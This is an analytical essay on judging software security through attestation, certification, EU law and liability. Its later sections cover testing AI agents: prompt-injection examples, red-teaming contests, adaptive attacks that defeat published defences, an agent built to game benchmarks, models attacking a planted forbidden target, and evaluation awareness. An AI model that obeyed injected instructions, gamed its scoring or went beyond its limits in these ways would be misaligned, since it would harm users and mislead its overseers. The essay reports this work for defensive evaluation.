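Google could judge its move to Rust from its own code and bug records. A hospital or government office that buys software usually has neither for the product, so it relies on what the vendor tells it or what outsiders can find. Once a sale or lawsuit depends on that evidence, the vendor has a reason to make it look good, so a measure that works well in a study can fail when used in a contract.

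### How rewards spoil a measure

Suppose a government buys from 100 vendors, half of them careful and half careless. At first, 40 of the careful vendors and 10 of the careless ones do threat modelling voluntarily. If the government picks one of these 50 at random, it has an 80% chance of getting a careful vendor. Then it makes threat modelling a condition of sale. All 50 careful vendors now do it, and 45 of the careless ones fill in a template just to qualify. The chance of getting a careful vendor falls to 50 in 95, or about 53%, which is barely better than picking from all 100 at random.

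A measure loses value as evidence once people are rewarded for scoring well on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. When a buyer requires a development practice, a few careless vendors may still learn something from the template, but the buyer can no longer use the practice to tell vendors apart.

Test results similarly become less informative when vendors can run the test in advance. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and the government's standard test can detect 10 of them. If the vendor has never seen the test, those 10 findings suggest that the rest of the program has vulnerabilities too. But a vendor that can run the test first will fix those 10 and get a clean official result with 90 vulnerabilities left.

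A buyer can make a test harder to game by keeping it secret, changing it often, or hiring people who choose their own attacks. Regulators and courts have less freedom, because it is unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about. They need measures that stay useful after publication, such as requirements that a vendor can meet only by doing what the rule-maker wanted. For example, a vendor can meet a requirement for stack canaries only by including them, but developers could meet a code review requirement by skimming the code.

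### The US attestation form

The US government tried practice-based evidence on a large scale. In 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, following an order that President Biden signed after hackers, allegedly Russian, got into federal agencies in the SolarWinds breach. Vendors had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain practices from the SSDF. Agencies couldn't buy from vendors that couldn't attest, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*.

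The form asked only for a statement. SAFECode's director, Lipner, points out in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that vendors didn't have to submit a description of their process. A vendor with a weak scanning tool could therefore sign as honestly as one with an excellent tool. Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that a false statement could bring a penalty under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. But that deters a dishonest vendor only if it expects to be caught.

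On January 23, 2026, OMB issued memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which withdrew the requirement. OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that the policy kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for insecure hardware.

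Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their risks. They may continue to use the attestation form. They may also contractually require vendors to supply, on request, a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. For cloud services, Vought advises asking for a list of the components in the running system. The memorandum refers agencies to the SSDF for further options.

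One critic quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* found it odd to call adherence to the SSDF unproven and then recommend the SSDF. These positions are compatible, because someone can think the practices are sensible and the signed form is worthless. The critic conceded that the value of self-attestation was debatable. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust agreed with Vought and called M-22-18 a "knee-jerk reaction" that put liability on vendors before anyone had established which practices work.

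"Unproven" is a fair description, because nobody has measured how much a full program of secure development lowers risk, and nobody seems to have checked whether vendors that signed the form sold safer software. But the tailored requirements each agency now writes for itself are also unproven, and Vought offered no evidence that they work better.

The word "burdensome" is harder to defend. Nick Leiserson, a former Biden administration official, told CyberScoop that the government had estimated the form took three hours and 20 minutes. Lipner, whose group represents the industry that had to sign, also didn't find the form especially burdensome, and complained mainly that it covered only part of the SSDF. Both were talking about the paperwork. A vendor with no security program would have had to build one, which costs far more, but the rule was intended to make vendors do that.

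The new policy may also create more paperwork than it removes. If 20 agencies each wrote a form as long as the old one, a vendor that sold to all of them would spend about 67 hours filling out forms instead of three. Lipner would rather vendors spend that time building secure software, and urges agencies to base any request on the SSDF. The law firm Morrison Foerster also expects more uncertainty for sellers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

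### Sending in an inspector

A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier's signed statement can have an outsider check it. The US Defense Department planned to do this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers how contractors protect sensitive information on their own networks. The program doesn't cover how they write software, but buyers face the same question of whether to trust self-reporting. In July 2026 the department suspended the move to outside assessment and told its buyers to accept only self-assessments during a 60-day review.

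McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, argue that self-reports had already failed. They cite industry assessments in which none of the companies reviewed was fully compliant. This finding shows that a buyer shouldn't take a claim of full compliance at face value, but not that most contractors were insecure, because a company that misses a single control isn't fully compliant.

They also use the government's figures to argue that the outside assessment is the smaller part of the cost. The Small Business Administration put the total for a small contractor at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one. The assessment therefore accounts for about $205,000, or 35%, and the rest pays for security measures that the contractor is required to take anyway.

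Their argument about capacity is weaker. The department had said that roughly 100,000 companies needed assessment and only about 100 assessors were available. McLaughlin and Rishikof reply that assessors had spare capacity and could have handled more than 400 assessments a month while working at half strength. But 100,000 assessments would take about 20 years at 400 a month, and about ten at double that rate, so spare capacity today doesn't mean there are enough assessors for the whole industry.

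### Common Criteria

Governments have decades of experience inspecting software products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor first writes a security target, a document stating what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against that document, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Many countries recognize one another's certificates.

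The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each combines documents, checks on the developer's process, and tests of the product:

| Level | Documents | Process checks | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of security functions, user guides | Product and version clearly labelled | Evaluators run their own tests and look for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL4 | Also a detailed design and source code | Also version control, development tools and security of the developer's premises | Evaluators also repeat some of the developer's tests and attack with somewhat more than basic skill |
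| EAL7 | Also mathematical specifications | Stricter versions of the same checks | Evaluators repeat all the developer's tests and attack as highly capable opponents |

A Common Criteria certificate draws on both kinds of assessment, but its evaluation assurance level (EAL) is easy to misread. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, and those claims may be modest. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile and made only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, objected that this made the certificate almost meaningless for a machine connected to the internet. Within a year, the Blaster worm was spreading through a buffer overflow in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP.

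High-level evaluations have also missed weaknesses. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab showed that small differences in timing could reveal secret keys stored on widely used Infineon security chips. By NinjaLab's count, about 80 high-level evaluations over 14 years had missed the problem. An attacker needed physical access to the device, special equipment and considerable skill, so the evaluations may well have ruled out easier attacks. But the laboratories followed the same method, so their clean results are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

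Evaluations also drew complaints about cost and delay. An evaluation can take a year or more and applies to one version in one configuration, so a customer who installs the latest patch may no longer be running the certified product. None of the seven levels requires a procedure for fixing flaws after release, although vendors can add one as an extra. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson criticized for rewarding leniency. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American program in 2006 and found that it lacked measures of its own effectiveness.

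The United States later moved away from general assurance levels towards detailed requirements and specified tests for each type of product. This stops vendors from choosing easy claims and makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. Every vendor also knows exactly what the test covers.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union wrote both kinds of evidence into law in its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and it divides its essential requirements into two parts.

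One part concerns the product, which the maker must sell with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must also protect data, control access, limit the ways an attacker can reach it, and be able to receive security updates. The maker assesses the product's risks to decide how these requirements apply.

The other part concerns how the maker handles vulnerabilities. The maker must list the product's main components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, and give people a way to report new ones. These duties last for a support period that the maker sets, normally at least five years.

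Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. On its own, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would give makers a reason not to look for them, since a vulnerability that nobody has found isn't known. The duty to test regularly removes much of that incentive, although regular tests can still be weak. Likewise, a duty to handle vulnerabilities well would help customers little if the product arrived with a default password that everyone knew.

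How a maker proves conformity depends on the type of product:

| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, word processors | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems | The maker if it fully applies recognized standards or holds a suitable EU certificate, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body or an EU certification scheme |
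| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | As for class II, unless the European Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

When it proposed the law, the Commission expected about 90% of products to fall into the ordinary group. Most makers will therefore assess themselves, as American vendors did under M-22-18. But they must also keep technical documents that authorities can demand, including a risk assessment and test reports. A maker that breaks the essential requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

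Makers that need an outside assessment can usually choose between two routes. In one, the assessor examines samples of the product and its design documents, and the maker then ensures that what it sells matches the approved type. In the other, the assessor approves and monitors the maker's whole system for designing, producing and maintaining its products. The law accepts either route as proof that a product meets the same requirements, so it doesn't settle whether evidence about products or practices is better. The second route probably suits software that changes every two weeks, like Firefox and Chrome, because no assessor could examine each version.

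Most of this isn't yet binding. Under the act's timetable, the rules for appointing outside assessors took effect on June 11, 2026, and the reporting duties on September 11. The remaining duties, including all the essential requirements, start on December 11, 2027. As of December 2026, a maker must warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, but the act doesn't yet require it to fix the vulnerability.

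The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. It could produce much better data on real attacks than the private catalogues, which disagree widely. But makers have to report an attack only once they become aware of it, so a maker that watches closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. If regulators or buyers judged makers by the number of reports, they would reward the less attentive ones.

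### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

A court usually gets involved after the harm. In the United States, a company that loses money because of faulty software can rarely recover it from the maker. Musser gives two main reasons: courts generally don't let people sue over purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and software licences disclaim responsibility for them. Lawsuits have gone ahead when software caused physical harm, such as when a faulty heart monitor burned a patient's heart.

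Supporters of liability think software makers have too little reason to invest in security. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) describes firms that deliberately skip good practices to save money and reach the market sooner, and adds that users often can't see a product's security features. The Biden administration called for liability in 2023, which raised the question of how insecure a program must be before its maker has to pay.

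*Standards for Software Liability* (Dempsey) argues that judges can't decide liability from existing development frameworks, because these describe a process. A vendor could follow the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and still produce an insecure product. The SSDF also lets developers identify their own risks. In the interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey points out that a developer who "lowballs" the risks can lowball the protections too. Safety rules for other products are more definite, such as the requirement that a lawnmower's blade stop within three seconds.

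Dempsey therefore proposes a law with three parts: a list of forbidden flaws (the floor), a test for other design defects, and a safe harbour that protects careful developers from liability. The list might contain a few dozen flaws, perhaps a hundred, including default passwords and path traversal.

Path traversal shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the online shop lets customers download an invoice by giving its file name, such as `invoice-1001.pdf`. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder". If an attacker types `../../customers.db` and the program follows that path, it sends them the customer database.

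1. **The floor.** The shop's owner sues the company that sold the software, and shows that the flaw was there and that a thief used it to cause a loss. Because path traversal is forbidden, the vendor is almost automatically liable. It can't escape by showing that it trained its developers.
2. **The design-defect test.** Now suppose the program did reject names containing `../`, but an outside component decoded the name again after the check, so a disguised version got through. If legislators had limited the floor to plain cases, the court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. The vendor could have given each invoice a random code and looked up the file in a table, so that no text from a customer was ever used as a file name. That would have cost little.
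3. **The safe harbour.** The vendor could still avoid liability by showing that it had followed the required development practices and that the flaw was hard to detect.

The proposal uses each kind of evidence where a court can best handle it. An expert can show a jury a forbidden flaw in the code. Records of good development practice are less reliable evidence that a product is secure, but they are reasonable evidence about whether its maker deserves blame. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) welcomed the proposal and compared it with the way courts already divide responsibility for car accidents.

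It is hard to decide which cases the floor should cover. Resilient Cyber's *Software* reports an objection from Jeff Williams, who helped create a widely used list of web vulnerabilities, that every type of flaw ranges "from completely obvious to insanely complex". He could imagine liability only for the obvious cases. This is a good objection to banning whole categories, but legislators could limit the floor to specific features that are easy to recognize, such as a default password or a database command built by pasting in a customer's text.

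The safe harbour also has problems. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, reports that a 2018 Ohio law already shields businesses from lawsuits over data breaches, relying mainly on NIST standards. Choi criticizes the hope that such documents can define a legal duty, because they offer flexible advice about managing risk instead of fixed rules. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, warn that firms may do only what the safe harbour requires, and that large companies might lobby for expensive requirements that do little for security but keep smaller rivals out. Bambauer and Teplinsky also acknowledge that policymakers lack good data on which behaviours improve code and by how much, but don't think they should wait for it.

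AI tools are changing which flaws count as hard to detect. In 2024 a vendor could plausibly have said that a 20-year-old memory error was hard to detect. After AI models found such errors in Firefox within weeks, that defence would be weaker for a well-funded company. A safe harbour based on a 2024 list of practices could protect a vendor that never used the AI tools its attackers were using.

### Malpractice, and the limits of suing over vulnerabilities

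Musser's more basic objection, made in 2025, is that liability proposals cover only vulnerabilities. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers inserted the destructive NotPetya program into accounting software made by the Ukrainian company Linkos. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. By Musser's account, each incident caused about $10 billion in losses. Linkos probably could not have stopped such a capable attacker, while CrowdStrike appears to have rushed out an untested update. Yet most proposals would expose Linkos to lawsuits and spare CrowdStrike, because no attacker was involved in the faulty update.

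A rule about vulnerabilities could also reward bad patches. In 2020 a commission created by Congress proposed that makers should be liable unless they released a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. A maker close to the deadline would have good reason to release a hurried patch, even if it fixed only part of the problem or was likely to crash customers' machines. Musser mentions an Intel patch that slowed some processors by up to half, which a court would treat as a success if it considered only how quickly the patch was released.

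Musser thinks the design-defect test would turn into an examination of practices anyway. Once someone has found a bug, fixing it is usually cheap, so an alternative design without it almost always exists. The dispute is then over how hard the developer should have looked for the bug. Musser would treat software developers more like doctors or lawyers, who must work with the skill normal in their profession but don't promise a good result. Customers can't judge that skill for themselves, so the law lets them sue for malpractice even over purely financial losses.

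Under this approach, the shop's owner would have to show, usually with the help of an expert witness, that the vendor cut corners. Only customers with a contract, and a few people in a similar position, could sue. The shop could recover its losses from the vendor, but the shoppers whose addresses the thief stole could not. Volunteers who give away open-source code would be safe from such lawsuits because they have no such customers.

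Musser would limit who can sue because one mistake affects every copy of a program. The 2020 proposal capped damages at 15% of a maker's annual revenue. Musser (2025) calculates in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that if the cap applies to each lawsuit separately, a company with 425 large customers could owe 425 × 15%, or 6,375% of its annual revenue. If the cap applies to all the lawsuits together, the first victims to win in court take the money and later ones get nothing. Musser suggests letting the maker combine the claims into one case so that a judge can divide the limited fund among all the victims.

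Malpractice law starts from what professionals normally do. If it applied to software developers, BSIMM's counts would become useful in court, and a vendor could defend itself by showing that it had copied its competitors' practices, whether or not those practices work. Musser replies that a jury can reject a custom that is clearly unreasonable, but admits that developers have no licensing system like that of doctors and that their work may be too varied to have a single custom.

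Lawsuits would at least bring out evidence that buyers can't get. A court can order a vendor to hand over its review records, its list of unfixed bugs and the emails in which someone decided to ship despite them. Musser hopes that repeated cases would reveal what careful developers do. The cases could also show whether a particular practice would have caught the flaw that caused the loss, unless the companies settled first and kept the records confidential.

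## Testing AI systems for security

Contracts, certificates and lawsuits over software mostly concern programs that carry out what their code specifies. Many products now also contain a language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a reply. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up records, send messages or spend money.

Suppose the online shop sets up an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An attacker sends an email that asks an ordinary question and then tells the agent to reply with other customers' addresses. If the agent does so, the attacker gets the same data that typing `x' OR '1'='1` once produced. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker puts text where an AI system will read it, and writes the text to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. In a related attack, called a jailbreak,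 users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find such failures. It is the main form of outcome-based assessment for AI.

### How an AI agent differs from an order form

A tester who types odd strings into the order form knows what a failure looks like, but nobody can fully specify correct behaviour for an agent. Sending a customer's address to a courier is part of the agent's job, and nearly the same action would be a breach if the recipient were a stranger. The shop can write rules for the situations it has thought of, but it wanted an agent partly because it couldn't list every request in advance.

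The agent's answers also vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same malicious email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, whereas the typed SQL text works every time. This makes fixes hard to confirm. If an attack works on 5% of runs and the shop makes a useless change, a single retest will still pass 95% of the time. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 60 repeats without a successful attack to be confident that the rate had dropped below 5%.

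When a test finds a failure, there is no single line of code to fix. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterized query, because it takes in its owner's instructions and an attacker's email together, and its response depends on billions of numbers set during training. The maker can train the model on examples of the attack or filter its input, but both make the attack less likely to work without removing the cause.

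Test results for AI systems also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's abilities and safety tests, on September 3. By September 22 the company had added two more models to the card and updated some of the tests. Retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, whereas a new version of Firefox keeps most of its old code, so a buyer has less reason to assume that last month's results still hold for an AI model.

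### Being good at security and being secure

News about AI and security is often about what a model can do to other people's software. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls "Critical". According to OpenAI, one way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. That ability doesn't show whether Astra would obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

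A more capable model can even be less secure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results for three models that OpenAI tested in August 2026. Hidden instructions succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, Terra in 3.32% and Luna in 2.94%. Sol did best of the three on OpenAI's test for health professionals and Luna did worst, so the more capable models were slightly easier to hijack here.

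Refusing malicious users is also different from resisting prompt injection, and Anthropic tests the two separately in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1. The shop's agent might refuse anyone who openly asks for stolen addresses but still hand them over when an email presents the request as company policy.

### Calculating an attack success rate

The usual measure of an AI system's resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that work. The division is simple, but testers can choose what to divide by. Suppose the shop's testers write 200 malicious emails aimed at ten different goals, such as stealing addresses or getting a false refund. They send each email five times:

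| What the testers count | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Emails that worked at least once | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Goals reached at least once | 8 | 10 | 80% |

All three rates come from the same afternoon's work. The shop's owner should worry about the last rate, though a vendor would probably like to advertise the first.

The result also depends on which attacks the testers choose. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if the claim is right, a buyer who consulted any other benchmark would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can hijack.

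With thousands of attempts, testers also often use another AI model to judge which attacks succeeded. When real successes are rare, even a small error rate in that model can greatly distort the count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks work, and the model correctly labels 90 of them but also labels 1% of the 9,900 failures as successes. The count will be 189, nearly twice the true number. Testers can avoid much of this error by checking the effect of an attack, for example whether the shop's bank account paid a refund.

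Finally, an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. A filter that blocks every email mentioning an address would protect the shop's customers but make the agent useless to them. The rate therefore means little unless testers also report how many legitimate tasks the system completes.

### The red-teaming competition of 2025

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan held what was then the largest public contest in attacking AI agents, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking.

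The organizers dealt with the lack of a specification by writing 44 scenarios, each with explicit rules and a definition of success. In one, the agent was a medical clerk who could look up 100 patients but was told to open only the current patient's record. Contestants had to obtain another patient's. In another scenario, the agent sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and contestants had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each.

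Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. Zou and colleagues themselves give a rate of 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, in which a contestant could try several times. The two figures would fit together if an average session had three or four attempts. The session rates varied with the attacker's goal and with whether the attacker typed to the agent directly or hid instructions in something the agent read, such as a log file:

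| Type of violation | Typed directly | Hidden in other material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting forbidden objectives | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often overall. Some of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios, but the result is still worrying for the shop, whose agent constantly reads emails from strangers. Every model also broke the rules repeatedly in every type of behaviour tested.

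An automated judge first decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had no reason to appeal when they were wrongly credited with a success, so those mistakes probably stayed in the total. The researchers used a stricter judge when they later chose 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark, a standard test that others can run.

The researchers tried these selected attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single try worked for between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 tries produced nearly all of them in most models. These rates are far above 3.3% mainly because the researchers had kept only attacks that had already worked on some model. Real attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked elsewhere. Attacks that beat the most resistant models were especially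 likely to work on others.

The contest also provides better evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed considerably in how well they resisted attacks.

### What happens after a hundred tries

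A rate of 3.3% may sound reassuring, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each try has a 3.3% chance of working and no try affects another, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The assumption that tries are independent is doubtful, however. The chance of success can vary widely between failures even when the average is 3.3%. If half of the shop's possible failures had a 6.6% chance on each try and the other half could never happen, the average would still be 3.3%. After 100 tries, an attacker would almost certainly have produced any given failure in the first half and none in the second, so the chance of having produced a failure chosen at random would be about 50%.

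Figures Anthropic published in February 2026 show this effect. VentureBeat reports that in one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but this happened only 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. This suggests that some of the tested situations were much harder to exploit than others.

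Learning by attackers has the opposite effect. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition saw the result of each attempt immediately and could revise the next one. Zou and colleagues warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3, which joined late, may be inflated because contestants had probably become better attackers by then. Defenders can learn too, and a shop that blocks any sender after five suspicious emails makes it harder to try 100 times. The 97% is therefore a useful warning about small percentages but a poor forecast for any particular system, so testers who need the success rate after 100 tries should measure it by making that many.

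### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most papers that propose a defence against prompt injection or jailbreaks test it on a fixed set of old attacks, or on automated attacks designed without that defence in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

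| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model's attention | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
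| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and the published attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. The defences hadn't changed between the two tests. A buyer who read only the first results would have thought these defences nearly solved the problem.

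The researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is Google's own. They checked every successful attack by hand because they had found that automated judges could also be fooled. Their figures are for a very strong attacker. They assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the detectors, they could see each one's confidence score, which a criminal might not be able to do. They chose not to study how much effort each attack took. A detector that eventually fails against experts may still stop most casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited part of a wider defence.

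They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a popular product that anyone may attack faces similar conditions. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

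### Scoring well without doing the task

The software that runs and scores a test can have vulnerabilities of its own. In April 2026, a team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent completed no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

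Some of the weaknesses were simple. One benchmark never checked the content of an answer, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, so an agent could get full marks by sending a pair of empty brackets. Other benchmarks supplied the correct answers along with the questions, or let the agent interfere with the program that scored it. The Berkeley researchers explain in their own post, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, that nobody had designed these evaluations to withstand a system that pursues the score instead of the task.

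The benchmarks measure whether agents can do useful work, and McGraw uses such benchmark failures to argue for examining how developers build AI systems. The failures also matter for security tests, which rely on similar scoring programs that can make an agent look more or less secure than it is. If the shop's agent crashes whenever it opens a malicious email, a poorly designed scoring program may record that the agent resisted the attack.

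The Berkeley team built its agent to cheat, so the study doesn't show that any company's published scores were false. But models that weren't built to cheat sometimes look for shortcuts too. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they weren't supposed to attack in the test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, substantially attacked that target in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems without cheating. OpenAI had picked the hardest problems to provoke this behaviour, and it cautions that Astra's result doesn't prove the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

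### Prompt-injection results from late 2026

OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injection by having it face an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The company then compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hidden instructions in two ways, one using GPT-Red again and the other using 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its contests earlier in the year:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
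| GPT-Red, success rate per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra did much better than Sol on both tests, but the improvement depended on the attacker. GPT-Red's success rate was 18 times lower against Astra than against Sol, while the rate on Gray Swan's test was only about three times lower. Gray Swan's rates, 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, count 15 attempts together, but that explains little of the difference. If the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, which is still only about three and a half times lower. Astra was probably best at resisting GPT-Red's kind of attack because it had trained against GPT-Red, so a buyer should give more weight to the Gray Swan result.

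Even that result may overstate Astra's security. Gray Swan's contestants wrote those attacks months before Astra's release, so they couldn't adapt them to it. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, where older models do worse partly because the attacks were designed to beat them. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that people who studied Astra for a few weeks would succeed more than 8.5% of the time, though nobody can say how much more without trying it.

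Each figure also applies only to the combination of model and safeguards tested. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, while Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model under two names. Their safeguards can send a request to a fallback model. Paddo writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened on the fallback, so testing only the main model would have missed them all.

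These results are hard to track over time. OpenAI has stopped using two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass almost everything in them, and it warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards. Retiring a test that no longer separates good models from bad ones is sensible, but it leaves buyers without a steady series like Android's yearly count of memory errors. TechRepublic points out that none of the percentages is the chance of a real break-in, which also depends on who attacks a system and what the agent can do.

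### Why testers carry on

Nasr and colleagues accept that no test can prove a defence secure, but they argue that testers should still try as hard as possible to break it and report whether they succeeded. A defence that has survived months of attack by skilled people who know its design deserves more trust than one that has survived a list of old attacks. Firefox's protected prototypes earned trust in a similar way when AI models repeatedly failed to get past them.

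Tests can also rank systems without measuring exactly how secure each one is. As with the hospital's two records systems, the shop can have the same attackers spend equal time on two agents. If one reveals customers' addresses five times as often, the shop has a good reason to buy the other. In the 2025 competition, Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best. Contestants didn't know which model they faced, so the companies' reputations can't have influenced which models they attacked hardest.

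A ranking needs more attempts than a buyer might expect. By the same arithmetic as for the trial of security practices, a test with an 80% chance of telling a 1% success rate from a 2% rate needs about

8 × (0.01 + 0.02) / (0.02 − 0.01)² = 2,400

attempts on each agent. To tell 0.2% from 0.4%, it needs 12,000. Those attempts should also cover many different situations, since sending one email 2,400 times would mostly reveal how the agents handle that email.

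The failures that tests find are useful in themselves. OpenAI trains its models on successful attacks and checks new models against jailbreaks found earlier. The shop can act on a failure even if it can't retrain the model. If testers get the agent to pay a false refund, the owner can require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount, whatever the overall success rate.

Some models recognise when they are being tested. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) drew attention to Anthropic's finding that this awareness influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its automated behaviour audits.

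A hospital choosing between two AI record clerks could run the same side-by-side trial it would use for ordinary records systems, but it should also give both clerks the same written rules, tell the attackers how each one defends itself, and record how much ordinary work each completes. It would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever a vendor changed the model, so the contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of model changes.

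## Secure development practices for AI systems

When a vendor tells the hospital that it has changed the model behind a record clerk, the hospital learns that its old test results may no longer apply, but not whether the new model is safer. The hospital might learn more from how the vendor builds and maintains its AI systems. McGraw has argued for this shift from testing products to examining development practices, but even less evidence supports AI practices than software practices. The main exceptions are designs that limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

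### The argument from 1998

McGraw's research group, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, published its case in May. The argument in BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) runs roughly like this:

1. Benchmarks are a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Once someone publishes a test, its questions can end up in the next model's training data, and most tests cover a narrow skill anyway.
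2. Even a good benchmark for a model would miss security, because security belongs to the whole system. The same model could be nearly harmless in an agent that only tells customers the shop's opening hours, and dangerous in one that issues refunds.
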